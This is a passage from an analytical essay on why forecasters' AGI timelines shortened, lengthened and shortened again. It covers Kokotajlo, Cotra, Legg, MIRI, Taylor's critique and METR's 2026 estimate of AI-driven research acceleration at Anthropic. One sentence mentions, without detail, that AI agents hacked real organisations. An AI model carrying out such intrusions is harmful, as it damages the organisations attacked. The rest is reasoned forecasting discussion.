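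He had also written down the most plausible story he could think of for AGI arriving soon, in which somebody built a popular app on a large language model and the revenue paid for larger models. He called this unlikely, but it had happened by 2024. Chinchilla hardly affected his timeline because he thought it had made models cheaper to run without making them much more capable.

His median stayed at 2045 because he thinks AGI will take a while if scaling stops and come fairly soon if it continues. Evidence that scaling was still working therefore made early dates more likely. Even so, keeping the same median after more than three years without AGI was a small move toward a shorter timeline.

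### Counting the reasons

The four forecasters made eleven revisions between them, if we count Irpan's move in 2020 and his new probabilities in 2024 as one each.

| Kind of reason | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Cotra | Irpan | Total | Given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Argument or model | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Private evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
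| Other people | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No reason listed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |

Forecasters cited public evidence more often than any other reason, which supports the weak claim that it drove the overall shortening. This support is thinner than the totals suggest, because forecasters gave a reason at the time for only 25 of the 86 years by which the four medians moved. Ten of those 25 years were Cotra's, and her reasons were mostly arguments rather than public evidence. Kokotajlo's median accounts for half of the 86 years, with no reason listed.

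Some entries could also fit other categories. Lifland's further thought about Cotra's update is counted here as an argument, but if he was partly deferring to her, the count for "other people" would rise to two. If Kokotajlo learned something at OpenAI that moved him to 2027, the count for private evidence would rise to one.

The four forecasters aren't independent either. Cotra thanked the researcher Carl Shulman for discussion of three of her seven reasons for moving earlier, including the top two, and thanked Kokotajlo for discussion of one. Lifland then thought about her update and went to work with Kokotajlo. Several of them could therefore have changed their dates because of an argument that began with Shulman, with each presenting it as their own reasoning. Irpan is the only one of the four with no obvious link to the others.

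Even professional forecasters can forget why they changed their forecasts. Lifland had wholly or partly forgotten his reasons for two of his four revisions, though both were only about two years old when he described them. People who forget their reasons are likely to substitute more respectable ones, such as surprise at GPT-4 rather than their friends' worry. Lifland and Cotra were unusually candid about social influence, so its low count probably reflects what people are willing to admit, or able to notice, more than how much it affected them.

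Small revisions may not need a reason. Cotra said that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days, or if someone had phrased the question differently. Lifland's two three-year revisions in 2024 could partly be this kind of noise.

People who publish their revisions are also an unusual group. *Updating my AI timelines* came from someone who had offered to bet against short timelines and had begun to feel seen as "a long AI timelines guy". Once he changed his mind, he had a reputation to correct, while someone whose view stayed the same would have had much less to announce. Others keep quiet about their forecasts. One reader of Cotra's update said their median was somewhat earlier than hers but they lacked the knowledge or courage to be more explicit.

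Some people have kept their timelines secret. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared saying so publicly would persuade others to build AI without persuading them it was dangerous.

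## Short timelines held before the public evidence

The hosts of that private talk were taking short timelines seriously two years before GPT-3, and others had done so for much longer. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that timelines followed the evidence, unless these people had evidence that most others lacked or ignored.

Someone might come to expect AGI early by extrapolating a trend that others overlook or by seeing private evidence. Selection could also make short timelines common in the field, even if nobody in it had learned anything special, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

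| Route to an early belief | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating a trend | A dated prediction that also says what AI will be able to do along the way |
| Private evidence | A later release that matches what the insider had implied |
| Selection into the field | Short timelines that predate the job |

### Predictions with steps along the way

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has one of the longest forecasting records. On 31 December 2011 he posted that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. This implies a median of 2027. The median wait in a log-normal distribution is the cube root of (mean wait)² × modal wait, which here is ∛(16.5² × 13.5), or about 15.4 years, counting from the end of 2011 to the middle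 of each year.

Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" to exist by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple problems it hadn't met before. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, chat and move a robot arm, is a reasonable candidate. It came out about two and a half years late, which isn't a bad miss for a forecast from 2011.

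People often cite Legg because his date hasn't moved, but keeping the same date as years pass without AGI requires some evidence that favors earlier AGI. In 2011 he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. If he had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by 2018, his probability for 2028 would have fallen to 40/90, or 44%. If he had learned only that it hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the median of his log-normal curve would have moved to 2030.

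Legg's recent forecast is still 2028, though perhaps for a different kind of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds by 2028 to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would match exceptional feats such as inventing scientific theories, three to six years after that. If he meant full AGI in 2011, his date has slipped into the early 2030s.

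Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* made many more claims that people could check. It is a year-by-year story published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. A reader who returned to it in 2025 thought it had anticipated reasoning models, elaborate software wrapped around language models, heavy investment in apps that didn't quite work, and a relative lull in 2024. The reader admitted to barely knowing how deep learning worked in 2021, and so couldn't tell how far the story was ahead of informed opinion. It may not have been very far ahead, since Kokotajlo remembers people at Anthropic and OpenAI telling him at the time that it seemed about right.

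This is good evidence that Kokotajlo got his short timelines by extrapolating, but weaker evidence for his AGI date, because the story mostly covers ordinary progress. He says *AI 2027* feels more speculative because it continues past the point where AI starts to speed up its own development.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, three months before OpenAI previewed o1. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms were worth about another half, so effective computing power grew roughly tenfold each year. He expected this growth to produce another jump by 2027 like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or removing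 limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it think much longer before answering.

o1 did roughly that. But Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so his success could reflect either extrapolation or private evidence. He said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, which doesn't separate the two very cleanly.

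His argument is weakest at the last step, because someone can be right about how fast computing power grows without knowing how much of it AGI requires. Legg's forecast has the same gap. Intermediate predictions help test whether capabilities are arriving on schedule, but they can't show how many more AGI requires.

### What changed at MIRI in 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published ordinary reasons for shortening its timelines, despite its reputation for having secret ones. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) lists four and adds that the list is far from complete. The first three were that AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, that the leading groups now named AGI as their goal, and that those groups looked closer to making money. The fourth was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which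 went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best within a few months.

MIRI's researchers thought AlphaGo contained no large conceptual advance, but they were impressed that existing techniques, given enough computing power, had met so few obstacles. They concluded that matching human performance in other domains might also take fewer breakthroughs than they had assumed.

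So MIRI did respond to public evidence, though not to language models. The surprise seems to have been real, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. Go is a limited guide to general intelligence because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but MIRI's stated shift was also limited. Its research staff gave "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, without reaching a consensus. They still saw a medium-to-high chance of it taking longer.

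Yudkowsky's timeline was hard to determine. In March 2016 he declined to name a year, saying that nobody had good knowledge of the question, but guessed from his own plans that he was working with a horizon of 8 to 40 years. An essay of his, excerpted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), says that "After the next breakthrough, we still won’t know how many more breakthroughs are needed". According to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he also made an even-odds bet in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. The bet is a poor measure of whether he expected AI that soon. The pessimist in such a bet can't collect if he is right, so it makes sense for him only if he is paid in advance, which makes the bet partly a loan.

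Private statements are harder to establish. In 2019 someone asked on LessWrong about reports that MIRI's leaders had very short timelines and were confident in them. Others answered with MIRI's public statements, and the person replied that these didn't sound like what they had heard. Another participant had heard a rumour that a researcher's remarks at a conference had scared everyone, including MIRI. The rumour came from other people at the conference, not from anyone at MIRI. Someone else in the discussion called the idea that MIRI was deferring to that researcher "not even remotely reasonable".

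The advice that reached the wider community was less careful than MIRI's own statement. In *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, a post that participants in the 2019 discussion quoted, Ray Arnold told readers that whatever their timelines had been two years before, they should probably be shorter now. This can't be right for everyone, since some readers had presumably expected AlphaGo. Arnold was open about how much he was trusting someone closer to the field, but a reader who followed his advice would have been relying on Arnold's trust in that person.

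### Jessica Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, which covers the period of the shift. She later wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that fear had kept her from saying much in public about her time there. In July 2019 she published the essay *The AI Timelines Scam*.

Taylor described an unnamed AI organisation, which one reader guessed was MIRI. By her account, it claimed that AGI would probably come within twenty years, and that many of the reasons for thinking so were secret because revealing them would help people build AGI even sooner. Outsiders therefore could not check the secret reasons.

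She also argued that an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is close, so people who say it is close find it easier to attract money and status. Short timelines would therefore spread even if they were wrong. Taylor added that somebody had discouraged her from writing a post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about it among rationalists would bring AI closer.

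In 2021 a reader asked whether anyone would defend that last idea, and a few people did. One recalled thinking in about 2014 that researchers could apply image techniques to music by treating songs as pictures of their frequencies. The first similar paper they knew of appeared in 2018, and they wondered whether a blog post would have led to it sooner. Another said that discussion of short timelines had somewhat influenced research into scaling laws, which encouraged OpenAI to build much larger models. That person still thought public discussion did more good than harm.

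If early believers were right about scaling laws, they helped produce the evidence that later seemed to vindicate them. This means that belief and evidence influenced each other, so we can't infer from the order in which they appeared which one led to the other. Their influence doesn't weaken the evidence, since GPT-3 worked regardless of what inspired it.

The most useful reply to Taylor distinguished a date from the reasons for it. Saying "timelines are short" reveals almost nothing about how to build AGI, though adding "because this obscure method works" might. An organisation whose reasons were dangerous to share could therefore still publish its dates, along with some predictions about what other people's AI would do and by when. MIRI knew how to make predictions and check them. Its 2017 update scored its ten earlier predictions about its own research on a five-point scale, and five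 matched exactly. MIRI made no comparable list of predictions about AI capabilities.

Much of Taylor's case also depended on her technical judgement that the arguments for AGI coming soon lacked merit. She said she would otherwise have written a substantially different post, or none. She told a critic that if everybody already knew deep learning couldn't reason, they should suspect that the executives and rationalists who expected AGI soon had been duped.

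### What later systems settled

Later systems gradually undercut that technical judgement. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who argued early that larger models would keep improving, recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper met with "much scoffing" in May 2020. OpenAI had trained a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for what looked like moderate gains. He may overstate how widespread the scepticism was, since Metaculus's forecast date for weak AGI moved eighteen years earlier that summer. By July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that deep learning couldn't reason at all was no longer tenable.

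The people Taylor criticised predicted the direction of AI progress better than she did. The twenty-year claim runs until 2039 and is still unresolved.

Her points about incentives and secrecy don't depend on how good AI turned out to be. Short timelines attract money whether or not they are true. We also can't infer from GPT-3's success what MIRI's unpublished reasons were, or whether they were good. OpenAI built GPT-3 by making a known kind of model much larger. To count this as confirmation of private evidence at MIRI, we'd need a document from around 2017 in which somebody there predicted it. MIRI's public list mentions the large amount of computing power behind AlphaGo, which is related but far from a prediction about language models.

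### Early beliefs inside the AI companies

People at OpenAI were better placed to have private evidence. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half bet on it arriving within fifteen years, or by about 2035. The Metaculus median for the weaker milestone was 2050 in early 2020. OpenAI had just published its scaling-law paper and was months from releasing GPT-3, so its staff may well have had evidence that was not yet public.

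Selection could explain the vote just as well. Suppose only one AI researcher in ten expected AGI within fifteen years, and these people were nine times as likely as the others to end up at OpenAI. Half the staff would then have short timelines, even if nobody had learned anything by working there. Comparing the votes of employees in their first week with those of colleagues who had been there for years would help show whether people arrived with short timelines or developed them at OpenAI. The vote is also mostly a way for colleagues to bond, according to Hao, and their estimates differ widely.

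Kokotajlo's move from 2029 to 2027 looks like a better case for private evidence, because it came around the time he joined OpenAI. However, the AI Futures Project's log is inconsistent about when he joined. One entry quotes him as saying he joined in early 2022 with a median of 2029. Another, for December 2022, has him joining late that year and his median dropping to 2027.

The month Kokotajlo joined OpenAI matters because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If he joined early in the year, he probably kept his 2029 median for some months there, and GPT-4 is a plausible reason he changed it. If he joined late in the year, his median fell at about the time he arrived, and new colleagues could have influenced him as much as any model. ChatGPT was also public by December, so people outside OpenAI had new evidence too. Kokotajlo has said that things went mostly as he expected after he joined,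 which suggests that what he saw didn't greatly surprise him.

Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was already about 2029 before he joined OpenAI, and the big drop in his timelines came in 2020. OpenAI hired someone with short timelines and may have made them slightly shorter.

Anthropic has gone further than any other AI company by making an official prediction. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that would at least match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance of this at about 6%. The researcher gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but complained that it had offered almost nothing anyone could check before the deadline.

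The main exception was a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. The researcher thought this hadn't come true, with some complications, and that it was a poor test anyway. An intermediate prediction is useful only if it tracks what is supposed to bring AGI closer, and Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40%, even though it was probably writing most of their committed code.

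The researcher worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, assuming fairly smooth progress. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers nearly three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, and would do virtually all of their work by December. The prediction will have failed if AI obviously can't automate most remote white-collar work, or AI research itself, by July 2027.

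The researcher's own extrapolation, in which models would complete METR's 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026, also looks too slow. In February, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already complete tasks of about 14 and a half hours half the time. METR later lowered that to 12 hours, and both estimates had very wide margins of error. This favours Anthropic's insiders over the extrapolation, but it falls well short of showing that they had good reasons for early 2027.

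### Right, but on what grounds?

Suppose an organisation says that AGI is near but won't explain why. An outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that its reasons are good. She puts the probability of rapid AI progress over the next few years at 80% if the reasons are good and 50% if they aren't. If rapid progress then occurs, the odds that the reasons were good rise by a factor of 80/50, from 1:3 to 1.6:3, or a probability of about 35%. Although the organisation now looks prescient, she should still think its reasons were probably poor.

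Ten such organisations all turning out to be right is not much stronger evidence than one, because the same few years of progress vindicated them all. People also tend to remember the forecasters who were right, because surprising predictions attract attention when they are made and more attention later if they come true.

The sceptics made mistakes too. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls his old view that human-level AI might, for all he knew, take thousands of years. He still thinks he was right in a sense, because no trend could have been reliably projected to a date for human-level AI. But he says he was wrong to put the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change, since not knowing when AGI would come was no reason to assume it was far away.

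The same ignorance was a reason not to name an early date with confidence. Given the public evidence in 2017, a careful person could have given AGI a substantial chance of arriving by 2035 and a larger chance of arriving later. MIRI's public position was close to this. The much shorter and more confident timelines that people attributed to it in private would have needed better evidence, which nobody has yet produced.

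## Whether forecasts moved in both directions and by the right amount

If forecasters respond to evidence, some of their revisions should predict a later date for AGI. In 2025, several prominent forecasts did move later, and by more than the passage of time alone can explain.

In 2025 several prominent forecasts did move later, and by more than passing time can explain.

| AGI forecast | Median in early 2025 | Latest median reached | Move | Most that passing time plausibly explains |
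|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 (January) | December 2030 (January 2026) | About 3.5 years | About 1.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 | About 4 years | About 1 year |
| Metaculus, harder question | April 2030 (February) | June 2033 (October) | A little over 3 years | About 8 months |

Kokotajlo gets the largest allowance because he had thought AGI might be very close. Even after that allowance, at least two years of the shift in his forecast came from a change of view.

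In November 2025, Kokotajlo said he had moved his forecast because things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project also built a new model that winter, and its dates were about three years later than the old model's. The group attributed the change mainly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all of the coding. So Kokotajlo and Lifland moved partly because progress was slightly slower than expected and partly because of a modelling choice. They also worked on the same model, so their moves aren't independent.

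It is harder to say why the Metaculus median moved later. The release of GPT-5, which many people found underwhelming, probably doesn't explain most of the 38-month shift, because 27 months of it had already happened by early August, about when the model came out, and the model was on trend.

This lengthening is still evidence against the idea that the safety community only rewards alarm. Kokotajlo was famous for his 2027 forecast, and he got embarrassing headlines when he moved it later.

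### The reversal in 2026

Timelines then shortened again. At the end of January 2026, METR published a revised set of time horizons, with longer tasks added and faulty ones removed. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, calculated from this set that the length of task AI could handle was now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That means it was doubling about every three and a half months, down from more than seven. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power, but said the current rate still suggested a median of about three years to AGI.

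Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved earlier that spring too, hardly changed their dates in August, and moved earlier again in November.

Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI seems not to fit the pace of AI progress. At the end of October 2025, its median date was October 2027. By 26 July 2026, the median was 23 August 2028, ten months later, even though AI had improved quickly in between.

Passing time alone could account for most of this. The question's tests also limit how much a better model can bring the date forward. A model that is much better at software engineering doesn't make anyone more likely to organise a Turing test, or to have a single system play *Montezuma's Revenge* and sit a maths exam. If forecasters had come to think that models could nearly pass and that nobody was in a hurry to test them, the forecast date would move later even as AI improved.

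The median on the harder question fell by nearly two years in the three months after the July reading, from October 2032 to 8 November 2030 by 26 October. It had barely changed between March and July. The weak median fell by almost a year in the same three months.

During that period Anthropic said in a risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AI agents had also hacked real organisations in several widely reported cases. Some of this was evidence about AI capabilities and some was publicity, and two readings of a median aren't enough to separate their effects. But it all happened before METR's report on Anthropic.

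### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's report is the best test of whether forecasters moved by the right amount. It came out on a specific date, it surprised people, and less than three months earlier one group of forecasters had published a model that gave a probability for what METR found.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Markus Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores Anthropic had recorded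 instead of testing the models itself.

In the central measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included models that Anthropic had never released. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval accounts for statistical noise, assuming METR's method is right, but not for the chance that another reasonable method would give a different answer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

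Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

Forecasters care most about that last part, because AI that speeds up AI research could lead to further speedups. A rough estimate for it is 80% of the gain in each case.

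| METR's figure | Speed compared with before | Speed from AI's share alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest across choices of analysis | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Bottom of the confidence interval | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Top of the confidence interval | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |

How surprising the report was depends on which figure is right. If the all-developer figure is right, Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 was about right and he had little reason to change his mind, but if the main estimate is right, his forecast was far off.

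METR gave less weight to the most dramatic numbers. Anthropic's staff, answering informal polls on Slack, said that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. That was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR called the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people had answered with little effort and because one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. (An engineer who writes code in a twelfth of the time still has to wait for the experiment to run.)

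This was consistent with METR's earlier standards. In its May review of a previous Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and automation was still spreading to more of the work.

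METR's team had thought a large acceleration unlikely before the report, since research tends to get harder and depends heavily on computing power. The result went against that expectation, so it is less likely to be wishful thinking. Most of the staff who worked on the project accepted the "about twice" judgement, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements and uncertainty among them, which is a reason to update less on the report.

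### The response five days later

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to imply that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They calculated that this speedup put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

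They focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best ones but no AI. In August, Kokotajlo's model gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. In November, everyone in the group expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

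They got there by several routes.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep the August model but discard every run that doesn't match METR's result | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which ideas are worth trying) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each point on the capability index adds to software research | July or December 2027 |
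| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The five methods in this table all depend on what was happening at Anthropic, and most of them use figures that Anthropic supplied. If those figures are misleading, the methods will tend to be wrong together, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods. The last method and one version of the third also rely on the kind of self-report that METR thought very weak.

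The first method is also questionable, because it keeps only the most extreme of the model's runs, fewer than 4% of them. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly speeding up research as an assistant, and not yet by making fully autonomous contributions. These two claims are in tension, though both could be true. To its credit, the group didn't adopt the February date. It noted that adding another condition, a 1.2-times speedup in May, made the filtered model's dates later, because the speedup then had to grow more slowly than in most of the runs that survived the first filter.

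### How far should a 4% surprise move someone?

The group's 4% makes it possible to estimate how much the report should have changed their minds. The other numbers here are only illustrative.

Someone starts with a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times or more. If it has, she thinks there was an 80% chance that METR would report something like this. If it hasn't, METR might still have reported it by mistake, because the index is flawed, say, or because the baseline was too low. Let *f* be the chance of that mistake. By Bayes' rule, her new probability that the speedup is real is

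(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × *f*).

If *f* is 10%, the probability that the speedup is real is 0.032 / 0.128, or 25%. If *f* is 1%, it is 0.032 / 0.0416, or 77%. Two careful readers who agree about AI can therefore read the same report and disagree about whether the speedup is probably real, because they disagree about how often reports like METR's are wrong.

To turn that into a date, she also needs to know how much a real speedup would matter. Lifland's old median of about 2030 corresponds to roughly a 20% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, assuming a constant hazard rate from November 2026. If we suppose the chance is 75% when the speedup is real, it must have been about 18% when it isn't, because the two have to average 20% when weighted by the probability of each case.

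| Chance of a mistaken report | Speedup is real | Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 32% |
| 3.3% | 50% | 46% |
| 1% | 77% | 62% |

On these assumptions, Lifland's median reaches 2027 only if he thinks the chance of a mistaken report was less than about 2.6%. That is a lot of confidence in an estimate that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and more than METR would have endorsed. The 1.7 figure comes from the middle of METR's range, so METR presumably thought the true number was about as likely to be lower as higher. Someone who adopted METR's view would be in the middle row.

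In this calculation, METR's report alone moves his forecast close to 2027 but not all the way. This doesn't show that he overreacted, because his group said the report was the biggest of many influences, and closing the gap between 46% and 50% doesn't take much more evidence. The 75% could also be too low.

The move from 2030 to 2027 is less extreme in odds than it sounds, since going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four. Kokotajlo's move in 2020 was about the same size in odds but changed his median by twenty years. The medians in 2026 had less room to move because they were already so close to the present.

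### Distrusting your own model

A forecaster could reasonably move further than the calculation implies, because the 4% came from a model and people don't usually believe their models completely.

Suppose she gives her model an 80% chance of being basically sound. If it is sound, the chance of the speedup was 4%. If it isn't, she has no strong view and would have said 30%. Her real prior was therefore 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 9%, more than twice the model's 4%.

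Now METR's report comes out, and she thinks there was a 10% chance of a mistaken report. Her probability that the speedup is real rises to 45%, instead of 25%. Her confidence in the model falls from 80% to 62%, because the report was much more likely if the model was wrong.

That second effect applies to everything else the model predicted. If she had been relying on the model for late dates in general, she now has less reason to believe any of them.

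The AI Futures Project did roughly this when they published a list of hypotheses about why the model had failed, covering both its settings and its structure, and said they couldn't reach strong conclusions. They had lengthened their timelines a year earlier because they assumed that AI wouldn't speed up research much until it could do all of the coding, and METR's finding also bears directly on that assumption. If METR is right, much of the 2025 lengthening came from a modelling error, and the November update partly reversed that lengthening.

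However, distrusting a model is not in itself a reason to move a forecast in one direction rather than the other. A model that predicted too little progress by 2026 could also be wrong about what comes next, for instance by underestimating how hard the last parts of research are to automate. A forecaster whose model has just failed should usually spread probability more widely, over late dates as well as early ones. The group's estimates for full white-collar automation before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so they still disagreed a good deal about what follows the first milestone. But they all moved in the same direction, and quickly. They said that they were publishing fast because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors but these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It is hard to be sure of that last claim five days after learning that an event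 with a forecast probability of 4% has happened.

### Was the update overdue?

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought many were overdue, because the companies had already described their own pace.

The published numbers give him some support.

| When | What became public |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report says AI has made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
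| September 2026 | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speedup of at least 1.5 times |
| Before METR's report | Its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimates 1.7 times |
| 5 November 2026 | METR estimates 1.9 times |

METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer unreleased models, Infobae reports. Each figure is well within the other's uncertainty range. Anthropic's 1.7 matches the AI Futures Project's 1.7 only by coincidence, since Anthropic's is the total speedup, including causes other than AI, while the AI Futures Project's is AI's share alone. Someone who had believed the earlier figure learned from METR that an independent group agreed, that the newest models continued the trend, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI. This was useful evidence, but it wasn't a 4% surprise.

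The group's August forecast appeared in the same month as Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic says its research is going significantly faster but less than twice as fast, which is easily compatible with 1.7 times as fast. Giving that less than a 4% chance looks overconfident, even for AI's share alone and three months ahead. The Metaculus median on the harder question gives Mowshowitz some further support. It moved earlier by almost two years between July and late October, and METR did not contribute to that change.

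People who waited have a decent defence. Anthropic profits if people think its models are improving quickly, and NDTV reported that it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. METR had said in May that the company's survey evidence was poor. An outsider could reasonably discount Anthropic's claims until someone without a stake had looked at the data.

The August report was also less informative than it could have been. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the data in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the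 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. So people who took the August report at face value would have updated too little, which wasn't entirely their fault.

Mowshowitz also thought that some people overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one serious possibility. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would have been surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a forecaster at 45% and one at 55% would make nearly the same bets even though their medians differ. They would differ mostly in what they say in headlines and how they plan for 2027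 passing without much happening.

### Evidence, or trust in METR?

Anthropic's redactions prevent most readers from checking the part of the report that matters. METR conceded that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence, since anyone can plot the public models' scores. But from those scores alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. The case for a lasting acceleration depends much more on models that nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic measured its models, METR analysed the measurements, and the AI Futures Project turned the analysis into a date, so readers had to trust all three.

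A reader can tell how much she is deferring to METR by splitting her update in two. The first part is how far the public graph and the stated intervals would have moved her if METR had seen nothing else. The second part, which is deference, is how much further she moved because METR had seen more and was convinced by it. Deferring may be sensible, since METR had months of access, no payment and a record of criticising the company. But she should defer only as much as she trusts METR, and she shouldn't describe all of that part as a response to evidence about AI.

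She also shouldn't count METR's report again each time somebody reacts to it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano announced alarming forecasts within days, but their reactions don't add a new measurement of how fast Anthropic is moving.

Anthropic's agreement is slightly different, because the company has seen the unredacted data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions because the details would help others go faster. Outsiders found the same argument for secrecy hard to assess in 2017, but this time an outside group had seen the evidence and published a number with an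 interval around it.

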